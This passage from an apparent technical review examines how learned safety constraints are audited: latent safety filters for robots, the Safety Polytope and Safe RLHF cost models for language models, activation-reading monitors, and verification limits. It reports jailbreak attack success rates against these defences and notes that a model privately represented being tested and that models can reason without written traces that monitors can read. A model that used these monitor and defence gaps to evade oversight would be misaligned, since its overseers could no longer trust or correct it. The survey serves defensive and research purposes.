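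$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+D\Big).$$

The proof has two steps. The first step bounds the effect of model error, which can make the barrier fall faster than predicted by at most $L\gamma$, so its true rate of change is at least $-\alpha\phi-L\gamma$. This lower bound is zero at $\phi=-L\gamma/\alpha$, so the barrier can't fall any further. Lutkus and colleagues had already proved this step. The second step accounts for the true state being potentially less safe than the reference state on its fiber, by at most $D$.

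Suppose $h$ is the number of metres by which the delivery robot exceeds its required distance from people. Let $L=1$, $\alpha=2$ per second, $\gamma=0.1$ metres per second and $D=0.4$ metres. The first term is $0.1/2=0.05$ metres and the second is $0.4$ metres, so the theorem guarantees $h\ge-0.45$. The robot could therefore come up to 45 centimetres closer to someone than the rule allows.

To guarantee safety, the developer builds the margin into the filter, which then enforces the stricter barrier $\phi-0.45$ instead of $\phi$. Model error can still push the stricter barrier down to −0.05, which leaves $\phi$ at 0.40 or more. Within the fiber, $h$ can be at most 0.40 below $\phi$, so $h$ never falls below zero. An auditor has to check the barrier condition again for the stricter barrier, because the robot may have no action that satisfies it at the new boundary. If $\phi$ is below 0.45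 everywhere, the filter permits no states.

A more accurate world model reduces $\gamma$ but leaves $D$ unchanged. To reduce $D$, the developer must change the encoder or restrict the states the robot can reach.

### Detectability and the cartpole experiments

Control engineers call a system detectable if every quantity that can't be inferred from its measurements dies away by itself. Safety requires less, because a hidden quantity that doesn't die away, such as the robot's total mileage, is harmless if safety doesn't depend on it. Mootz and colleagues call a constraint safety-detectable if safety doesn't depend on any quantity that is both hidden and growing.

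For linear systems that meet certain technical conditions, they prove that every barrier satisfying the theorem's conditions carries over with a finite margin if the constraint is safety-detectable, and that none does otherwise. An engineer who knows the system's equations can check whether the constraint is safety-detectable with a short matrix calculation before training a policy.

A finite margin can still be too large to be useful. In one example, the hidden quantity decays at a rate $a$ while the visible quantity keeps raising it. The latent barrier stays at 0.5 throughout. With $a=0.8$, the fiber defect is 0.4 and true safety never falls below 0.1. True safety falls to zero with $a=0.5$ and towards −0.5 with $a=0.25$.

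Mootz and colleagues next studied a cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. True safety is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed keeps enough information for balancing. In two simulated runs, this encoder produced identical latents, but one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

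They also trained 60 encoders that compress the cart's four state variables into two latent variables. Half had an extra training objective, a safety readout, which rewarded the encoder for keeping the cart's position recoverable from the latent variables.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders with a safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
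| Encoders for which the estimated margin left any permitted states | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A defect of 0.803 means that two states with nearly the same latent can differ by about 1.6 metres in their distance from the end of the track. The safety readout reduced this difference to about six centimetres without making the policy worse. The plain encoders had slightly lower model errors, so an auditor who compared only those errors would have preferred them, even though none of them could support a proof.

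The last row of the table measures what the theorem could prove, not how the carts behaved. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track. The exception was a plain encoder, which the table leaves out. Its barrier was still at 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. The margins are estimates from sampled states, so they don't certify any of the encoders. Calculating them requires the cart's true position, which a robot that works from images may not have.

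### Three filters with the same miss rate

A month later, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) examined what an auditor can learn from recorded actions and their outcomes when nobody can compute the fiber defect. In the paper's simulation, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze. The filter receives the ball's position and velocity and two small camera images. In each episode a block stands in a random part of the maze, and only the images show where it is.

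The filter checks one action at a time, and each action is five pushes on the ball. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard when it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either under the five pushes or as it then brakes. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the actions were hazards.

The researchers compared three encoders. The first belonged to a world model trained without safety labels. The second had the same design but was also trained to predict the labels. The third was a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the labels. They trained the same kind of classifier on top of each encoder and used conformal calibration to set its threshold so that it would accept at most 2% of hazards on average.

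| | World model's encoder | Encoder trained jointly with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The three filters are equally good by overall miss rate, the measure that the calibration controls. But the first two miss far more of the hazards caused by the block. Those hazards have little effect on the overall rate because most hazards involve walls. For example, if the block causes a tenth of all hazards, a filter that misses 15% of those and 0.5% of the others has an overall miss rate of just under 2%.

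In each of the 600 scene pairs, the ball, velocity and action are the same but the block is in a different place, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the world model's encoder always treated the two scenes alike, rejecting the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The latents of the two scenes were almost identical, even though the block was in the images.

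An auditor could demand a separate 2% limit for block hazards, which would require at least 49 block hazards for calibration. That would protect the ball, but the world model's latent would still not show where the block is, so in the scene pairs, a filter that refused 98% of the hazards would also have to refuse about 98% of the safe actions. Setting a limit for each type of hazard replaces a hidden danger with visible refusals of safe actions, but someone must know which types to list.

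Mootz and colleagues measure the share of safe actions that a filter must refuse to block every hazard. They divide the latents and actions into cells of similar cases and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell holds 60 safe actions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third holds 10 safe actions and nine hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the second and third cells to block every hazard. It then refuses 40 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. The general proof uses the same count with more cells.

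With 100 groups of latents and nine groups of actions, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's encoder, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder. With 200 groups of latents, which make the cells smaller, it fell to 84–86%, 78–81% and 37%, so an auditor should only compare encoders at the same resolution. The calibrated filters' classifiers can distinguish between cases within a cell, so the overlap is not a lower limit for those filters.

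How often safe actions are refused depends on the classifier as well as the latent. The same kind of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions when it received the full true state, which contains everything it needed, including the block's position, but only 16.1% with the separate encoder.

Finally, the researchers used a planner to steer the ball toward a goal with each filter in place. Goal and stop rates cover the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable, and contact rates cover all 150.

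| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full true state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's encoder | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The separate encoder was the only one of the three that let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter. It also had the most contacts in total, since a ball that stops early has fewer chances to hit a wall. The 2% limit doesn't cover these runs, because the calibration used random actions and the planner proposes different ones. The evidence comes from one maze and one world model, with a single training run for each of the first two encoders.

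### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

The maze camera recorded the block, but sometimes no sensor records what matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two versions of this problem on a real robot arm. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is currently violating a safety constraint. In a prediction gap, they show a failure once it happens but give too little warning.

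In the experiment on the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials when the filter used colour and infrared cameras, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials when the filter used only a colour camera.

In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour camera shows spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

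A simulated version of the wax task shows how badly an estimation gap can distort a filter. A vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the colour images showed burn damage only after it had left. The colour-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, where it overheated without any image showing a failure.

Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. For estimation gaps, they estimate how much of the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ an observation $X$ removes:

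$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before the observation and $I(Y;X)$, the mutual information, is the reduction. A value of 0 means that the observation gives no information about safety, and 1 means that it settles the question. In practice they train a simple classifier on the encoded observations and calculate a lower bound from its errors.

In the wax task, the colour camera scored 0.22 and the infrared camera 0.80. Their ordinary accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most examples were safe and a classifier can score well by rarely predicting danger. In the rice task, the colour camera scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see in colour, so this diagnostic can't find a prediction gap there.

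The second diagnostic gives the world model a short history, has it predict 16 steps ahead without new observations, and compares its safety predictions with what happened. Across all the rice data, the models with and without touch performed almost equally well. Where their predictions differed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. As in the maze, the overall score barely reflected this difference because most cases were easy.

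### Situations unlike the training data

A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere, so a filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the action.

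The UNISafe method trains several networks to predict the next latent and measures how much their predictions disagree. It treats strong disagreement as a failure in its own right, so the filter steers the robot away from situations that the world model can't predict reliably. The method was tested in 1,000 simulated runs in which a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
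|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe also uses conformal calibration, but its guarantee limits how often the filter mistakenly flags familiar situations as unfamiliar. It does not limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar situations, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on. Seo and colleagues describe the guarantee as an assurance about one component, not the whole system.

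Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. When the two have recently differed a lot, their filter becomes more conservative by allowing for a wider range of possible latents and basing its action on the least safe of them. In the two-number system, though, the predicted and observed latents always agree, so the filter would never become more conservative.

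### Which remedies add information

Margins, stricter thresholds and alarms for unfamiliar situations make a filter more cautious without giving it any new information about the state. In the rice experiment, Kim and colleagues calibrated both filters to allow about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, each let the arm pour in 14% of 50 runs. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of runs and the colour-only filter in 18%. Calibration made the colour-only filter as safe as the other one, but mainly by making it block most pours, whether or not they were harmful.

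A second encoder can recover only information that the first one discarded, such as the block in the maze images. Two states that produce the same observation get the same latent from every encoder, so no encoder can recover the wax's temperature from a colour image that doesn't show it. A new sensor can add information that the old observations lacked.

Changing what an encoder learns can also preserve information, as the safety readout did for the cart's position. Toso and colleagues instead trained their encoder so that another network could recover the robot's actions from the first and last latents of a short sequence, which would be impossible if the encoder discarded a direction that the actions affect. With this encoder, the feedback controller that had failed every trial with the pole succeeded in every one. But this training protects only what the robot's actions can change, which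 excludes a traffic signal, for example. The world model in the maze had the same training objective, and its encoder still lost the block, which the ball's pushes don't move.

Kim and colleagues' remedy for the wax task is harder to classify. They trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with 15% before. Yet the model's encoded images scored 0.15 for information about safety, no better than before. The model had apparently learned from the infrared images that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

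Letting people choose the constraint later doesn't restore lost features either. In Agrawal, Seo and colleagues' *AnySafe* (2025), a user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and the filter keeps the robot's latent sufficiently different from the picture's. If the encoder has discarded what makes the situation dangerous, the filter can't recover it. The calibration also covers only the similarity measure between latents. The filter applies the resulting threshold to a learned value function, whose errors the paper assumes are small.

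An auditor can test for a missing feature without access to the latent by comparing paired scenes on the street, as in the maze. The delivery robot would approach the same crossing twice, at the same speed and in the same light, with only the pedestrian signal changed. If its decision never changes across such pairs, it isn't using the signal, even if its average miss rate is low.

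## Learned constraints inside language models

A chatbot needs constraints that nobody can state in terms of distance or speed, such as not helping someone commit a crime, so developers learn them from answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Some developers also compute the constraint from numbers inside the language model, the network that writes the chatbot's answers, so both the constraint and the numbers it uses come from training.

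### The Safety Polytope

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats text generation as a constrained Markov decision process in which the language model is the policy. The state is all the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added. The transition probabilities are therefore trivial, and the difficulty lies in the cost function.

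To choose a token, a language model passes the text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The Safety Polytope (SaP) takes the activations from one layer, which number 4,096 in Llama2-7B. A concept encoder turns them into 16,384 features by computing weighted sums and replacing negative results with zero. Training penalises large feature values, so most features stay at zero and each is more likely to represent a single concept.

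The text counts as safe if its features $\tilde{\mathbf f}$ satisfy all $K$ inequalities

$$\phi_k^\top\tilde{\mathbf f}\le\tilde\xi_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Each inequality allows everything on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The polytope is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. Training adjusts the encoder, the weights $\phi_k$ and the thresholds $\tilde\xi_k$ together, so that safe examples satisfy every inequality and each unsafe example violates at least one.

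If the activations are outside the polytope, SaP looks for the smallest change that would satisfy the inequalities. It then overwrites the activations with the result, and the remaining layers produce the token. For example, if a constraint requires two features to add up to at most 1 and they are 0.9 and 0.6, SaP looks for a small change that lowers their sum by 0.5. The search runs for 100 steps, reducing a score that combines the size of the change with a penalty for violations, so the activations may still be outside the polytope when it stops.

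Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. They trained each polytope on the three most effective attacks, leaving out an adaptive attack reserved for testing. Attack success is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer.

| Model | Average attack success without SaP | Average with SaP | Adaptive attack without SaP | Adaptive attack with SaP | Polytope's accuracy as a classifier |
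|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 60% | 2% | 91% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 100% | 14% | 91% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 100% | 100% | 84% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The tested models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how SaP would perform on the far more capable models of late 2026.

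The adaptive attack still succeeded against Qwen2 every time, while the other eight attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. An attacker can choose which attack to use, so an auditor should look at the worst result as well as the average.

Steering also made Ministral produce incoherent text under many of the attacks. Incoherent text is rarely harmful, so some of the improvement may come from useless answers, just as a robot that stops early has few collisions. The MMLU scores don't measure this incoherence because they come from ordinary questions, not attacks.

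Chen and colleagues also tried making the model refuse instead of steering it, by substituting "Sorry" for every token that the polytope flagged. This cut Ministral's average attack success to about 0.2%, but its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, evidently because the polytope was flagging many harmless answers. Steering had kept these false alarms from affecting the score.

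An auditor can't judge a steering method by its accuracy as a classifier. On Llama2, an ordinary neural network classified 97% of test examples correctly, and the polytope classified 91% correctly. But the GCG attack succeeded 27.1% of the time against steering with the ordinary network, compared with 0.4% against steering with the polytope (SaP). On Ministral, steering with the ordinary network raised the success rate of another attack, AutoPrompt, from 48.3% to 74.3%.

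### From "inside the polytope" to "safe"

The polytope idea came from CoCoRL, which certifies a policy as safe if its expected feature totals are a mixture of those of safe demonstrators. CoCoRL's theorem would justify calling everything inside the polytope safe if its premises held for SaP.

CoCoRL needs features that are known in advance and capture everything the cost function depends on. SaP learns its features and boundaries from the same labels, and neither the features nor the boundaries can account for a harm that the chosen layer's activations don't represent. When SaP steers the model, it overwrites those activations, so the features may satisfy every inequality while the remaining layers still produce harmful text. A robot, by contrast, can only reduce the time it spends close to people by keeping away from them.

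An auditor can check for this by running the finished text through the unsteered model and recomputing the features. Qwen2's failure probably had a different cause. Even with the polytope's flags set to trigger "Sorry", the adaptive attack succeeded 90% of the time, which suggests that the polytope did not flag most of those harmful answers.

The theorem also requires each cost to be exactly a weighted sum of features. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent many concepts as directions in activation space, which would make flat boundaries a natural choice. But when they removed the concept encoder and drew the boundaries directly on Ministral's activations, seven attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% with no defence and 1.7% with the encoder. Weighted sums of the encoded features work better, but the polytopes still misclassified 9% to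 16% of test examples.

The labels make an exact weighted sum even less likely. Chen and colleagues interpret a label as showing whether the expected cost from that point on stays within the budget. Even if each token's cost were a weighted sum of its features, the expected future cost would depend on the features of tokens the model hasn't written yet, so it need not be a weighted sum of the current features.

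CoCoRL requires all its demonstrations to be safe. Its algorithm for finding their convex hull is impractical for SaP, because with $N$ examples and 4,096 dimensions the running time grows like $N^{2048}$. Chen and colleagues therefore train a classifier on safe and unsafe examples. Suppose the examples have a single feature, with safe values between 0.1 and 0.4 and unsafe values all at 0.9. CoCoRL would certify values from 0.1 to 0.4. A classifier might put its boundary at 0.65 and accept a new example at 0.6, even though no example shows that 0.6 is safe.

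For the attack experiments, Chen and colleagues also gave every token in an answer the label of the whole answer. If a model answered the same prompt twice, and both answers had the same first ten tokens before one turned harmful, the activations for those tokens would be labelled safe in one answer and unsafe in the other.

Finally, CoCoRL's theorem is about expected totals over a policy's behaviour, but SaP checks the activations for one text at a time. Suppose one feature measures how much a text is about a poison and another how much it gives instructions. An encyclopaedia article about the poison is at (1, 0) and a cake recipe is at (0, 1), and both are harmless. In CoCoRL, the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) can represent a harmless policy that writes the article half the time and the recipe the other half. In SaP, the midpoint represents a single text that partly explains how to prepare the poison.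 Polytopes are convex, so any polytope in these two features that allows the article and the recipe also allows that text. The encoder could learn another feature that separates the harmful text from the harmless ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

SaP's check is stricter than CoCoRL's in one respect. If every token's true cost is at most $\xi$, the expected discounted total cannot exceed $\xi/(1-\gamma)$. But applying this bound also relies on the learned inequalities measuring the true cost.

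So none of the four premises holds in the form the proof needs. Chen and colleagues say that their work "lacks a more rigorous understanding of SaP". They note that existing results on how many labelled examples are needed to learn a polytope "depend on strong assumptions that are hard to verify in practice". One such assumption is that some polytope perfectly separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones. Even if that were true, the resulting bound would cover only new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, not prompts an attacker has designed to get past the polytope.

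### Two boundaries for each kind of harm

A July 2026 follow-up by Uehara, Imai and colleagues, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, used much simpler polytopes than Chen and colleagues, who had needed about 20 to 30 boundaries for the best defence. Uehara and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each of the 14 kinds of harm in BeaverTails, a public collection of labelled questions and answers. They also trained the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the original activations.

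On Qwen3.5-9B, two boundaries gave the best results for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. One category needed three, and the paper gives no result for the other. The paper has no results for randomly placed boundaries on this model, so the evidence that its method reduces the number needed comes from the older Qwen2-1.5B. On that model, using fewer boundaries sometimes lowered accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy fell from 93.1% with five randomly placed boundaries to 83.3% with two.

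A polytope with only two boundaries takes less compute to run and is easier to inspect. But the accuracies were measured on test examples from the same collection as the training data, and Uehara and colleagues leave resistance to attacks to future work. Even a highly accurate polytope can raise many false alarms when harm is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a polytope catches 97% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, then in a million answers it catches 970 harmful ones and flags about 30,000 harmless ones. Only about 3% of the flagged answers are harmful.

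The study also gives auditors a reason to repeat their tests after each update. In the two models tested that were trained to follow instructions, later layers tended to work better for classification, though the trend was statistically clear in only one. The version of Qwen3.5-9B without that training showed no such trend. Uehara and colleagues think the training moves safety information to later layers. If so, further training could make a polytope fitted to the old activations less accurate.

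### Safe RLHF and cost models that read text

Another approach learns the constraint from the text itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to raise that reward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two separate models. A reward model $r$ learns which answers people find more helpful, and a cost model $c$ learns which they find more harmful. For requests $x$ and answers $y$, the training problem is

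$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[c(x,y)]\le d .$$

The method also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point. It enforces the constraint with a penalty whose weight rises when the average cost is above the limit $d$ and falls when it is below. The cost model scores only finished answers, so it doesn't have to label the first few words of a harmful answer separately.

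*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the collection, justifies keeping the two models separate by reporting no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether people had labelled an answer safe. A high reward is therefore little indication of whether an answer is harmful.

Training also relies on the cost model for the average cost it compares with the limit. *Safe RLHF* estimates this average from a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) does the same for models that also take images. *BeaverTails* used the cost model again to compare answers from the language model Alpaca-7B before and after Safe RLHF. As with the robots' learned constraints, a lower score only confirms that training worked, so an auditor also needs ratings from people or from a judge trained on different data.

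Later work has mostly changed how the limit is written or enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adaptive one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. The same paper also describes two variants of Safe RLHF: the Seldonian version from 2025 and RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These changes can address a few terrible answers hidden in a good average, but a guarantee about learned costs is still wrong if the cost model gives low scores to a new kind of harmful answer.

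Li and colleagues could detect such errors in their robot experiments because a simulator supplied the true cost. Text has no such reference, so developers often compare one learned check with another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, assesses each conversation after it replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

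These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harm that both checks missed. But cases where the two checks disagree can be informative. The company reports that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, and has helped improve the other classifiers.

### Monitors that read activations

A cost model that reads text can miss a plan that the language model never writes down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says this concern has grown as models have become more capable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

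Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is working on monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of the company's production monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its two parts both start as copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second predicts the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the difference between the predicted and original activations.

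In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had represented that it was being tested without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description can also omit a small but important fact, as an encoder can. If a danger signal accounts for 0.1% of an activation's squared length, omitting it raises the relative squared error by only about 0.1 percentage points.

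Before descriptions can serve as a constraint, someone also has to decide which ones should trigger an alarm and measure how often harmful behaviour fails to trigger one. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

### What a separate constraint model gives an auditor

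Even without a theorem, an auditor can keep a separate constraint model fixed, test how well it works on new examples and report the results separately from the language model's helpfulness. A cost model that reads text can score answers from any language model, so an auditor can use it to compare successive versions or rival products. A polytope works only with the network whose activations it was trained on, but it can detect signs of danger that don't appear in the text.

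A separate model can also show where a check went wrong. Chen and colleagues found that some of SaP's boundaries had specialised, with one responding strongly to bullying and another to kidnapping. If a threatening message gets through, an auditor can see how far it was from each boundary. The developer can then retrain the polytope without changing the language model's weights, but would need to test the whole steered system again.

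Reviewers can also use the constraint model to focus on the answers that are most likely to be harmful. Suppose it accepts a million answers, of which 10,000 are close to a boundary. Reviewers check 1,000 of those 10,000 at random and find 50 harmful ones, so the 10,000 probably include about 500 harmful answers. They also check 1,000 of the other 990,000 at random and find none. By the $3/n$ rule, the 990,000 could still include about 3,000 harmful answers. Only more human review can lower that bound, even if those answers are far inside the polytope.

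A second constraint model can help estimate how many harmful answers the first one misses. Suppose reviewers confirm 100 harmful answers found by the first model and 90 found by the second, with 78 on both lists. If the models miss answers independently, the second finds about 78% of all harmful answers, so there are about 115 in total. The two lists contain 112 different answers, which leaves about three that neither model found. However, if both models were trained on the same labels, they are likely to miss the same answers, and the number missed by both could be much higher.

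An auditor therefore needs a second check that is built differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested one that needs no labelled training examples. They selected individual neurons in language models based on the passages that activate each neuron and the neuron's effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. A weaker detector can still help an auditor if it finds harmful answers that the main one misses.

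## What no check after training can show

More tests, a better sensor or a second detector can close some of the gaps in an audit. There are four general arguments that other gaps will remain whatever tools the auditor has: checking a network takes too much computation, no program can do it, tests miss behaviour that appears only in use, and no proof can show that a constraint is the right one. Some of these arguments apply much less widely than their proponents claim.

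### Cost in the worst case

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives an ambitious version of the argument from cost:

1. The more capable a system is, the more harm it can do, so society tolerates fewer failures.
2. For very capable systems, the tolerated failure rate therefore approaches zero.
3. Checking that a policy's failure rate is below such a tiny threshold is coNP-complete.
4. The check therefore becomes infeasible just when society needs it most.

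A yes-or-no question is in coNP if, whenever the answer is "no", there is a counterexample that can be checked quickly. For example, one unsafe input refutes the claim "this policy is always safe". The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in coNP, and nobody knows a fast method that answers them in every case. The third premise is therefore closely related to the NP-hardness of network verification.

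To prove it, Yao takes a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables and builds a policy that reads $m$ bits. The policy acts safely if the formula is true for those bits and unsafely otherwise. The policy is therefore always safe exactly when the formula is a tautology (true for every input), and recognising tautologies is coNP-complete. If the formula is not a tautology, the policy is unsafe on at least one of the $2^m$ inputs, so its failure rate is at least $2^{-m}$. Checking the policy against any tolerance below $2^{-m}$ therefore determines whether the formula is a tautology.

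Because of this threshold, the proof doesn't support Yao's conclusion that a tolerance of one in a billion is out of reach for any sufficiently complex system. One in a billion is below $2^{-m}$ only if $m$ is at most 29, and a policy that reads 29 bits has about 537 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. If the policy reads 100 bits, the tolerance is far above $2^{-100}$ and the proof doesn't apply. Three billion random tests without a failure would then put the failure rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence, as long as the auditor can draw inputs as they occur in use. The proof does establish that ruling out every failure is hard in the worst case.

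The "worst case" here is the network that is hardest to check, but the developer can choose one that is easy to check. Suppose the delivery robot's network, however large, passes its speed command through a final step that replaces anything above 1 m/s with 1 m/s. Anyone can prove in one line that the robot never commands more than 1 m/s. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed to answer a question grows across an infinite family of networks, not how hard the question is for any one network. POLICEd RL and the car's safety filter were also designed in a form that makes the proof easy. An auditor can require the developer to supply a proof with the network. Auditing is still possible under this rule, though some safe networks will fail because nobody has found a proof for them.

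Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that capable systems search for edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to demand safety on the worst inputs, but it doesn't make it harder to prove that a well-chosen network is safe, unless its designer wanted the check to fail.

Yao's experiment doesn't support the paper's further claim that safe networks have measure zero, which would mean that a randomly chosen network has zero probability of being safe. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372%, or about one in 270, met a hazard limit of 1%. The proof also has a gap. Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights, which implies that a network with more than the required margin stays safe after any sufficiently small change to them. The set of safe networks therefore has positive measure.

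The practical argument is stronger. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, points out that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that software written to be checkable will match machine learning at what machine learning does best. These problems matter little for a car if a small filter can enforce the limit, but a chatbot has no such filter because recognising a harmful answer itself takes a large learned network.

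Yao ends with three options: limit capability, accept risks that nobody can rule out, or develop systems that are safe by construction. The capped speed command is a very small example of the third option.

### Undecidability

Some writers make the stronger claim that verification is impossible, however much effort goes into it. *The Verification Gap* cites Rice's theorem of 1953 as part of its argument that no universal algorithm can guarantee future safe behaviour. Under the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

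No algorithm can decide whether every possible controller is safe. For any program $P$, we can build a robot controller that waits while $P$ runs and drives into the nearest person if $P$ finishes. This controller is safe if and only if $P$ runs forever. A checker that worked for every controller could therefore tell whether any given program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

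Unlike an arbitrary program, the delivery robot's network always stops after a fixed number of additions and multiplications for each observation. If it reads 20 lidar distances of 16 bits each, it has $2^{320}$ possible inputs, or about $2\times10^{96}$. No computer could try them all, but because the number is finite, there is an algorithm that always gets the right answer. The complete verifiers that Marzari and colleagues survey find that answer without trying every input. The problem also stays finite over many decisions if the number of steps is limited and the model of the environment has finitely many states. Without such limits it may not, because a network that feeds its output back into itself can imitate any program if it has unlimited precision and time.

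*The Alignment Trap* also contains an undecidability theorem. Given enough time, a computer can settle any coNP-complete question by trying every input, so Yao's two results can't both apply to the same class of systems.

AI agents are closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by saving files and running code it has written. The model alone, with a limit on the length of its text, is a finite function. With unlimited storage and the ability to run its own code, it can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to such agents as a class. A real agent has a finite disk, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but a one-terabyte disk has $2^{8\times10^{12}}$ possible states, which is far too many to check in practice.

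Even where Rice's theorem applies, it is possible to prove things about particular programs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a data-compression library, into Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The AI then proved the translation correct for every possible input. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that returns a correct "yes" or "no" for every program. A developer can use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown" and keep to programs for which it returns "yes".

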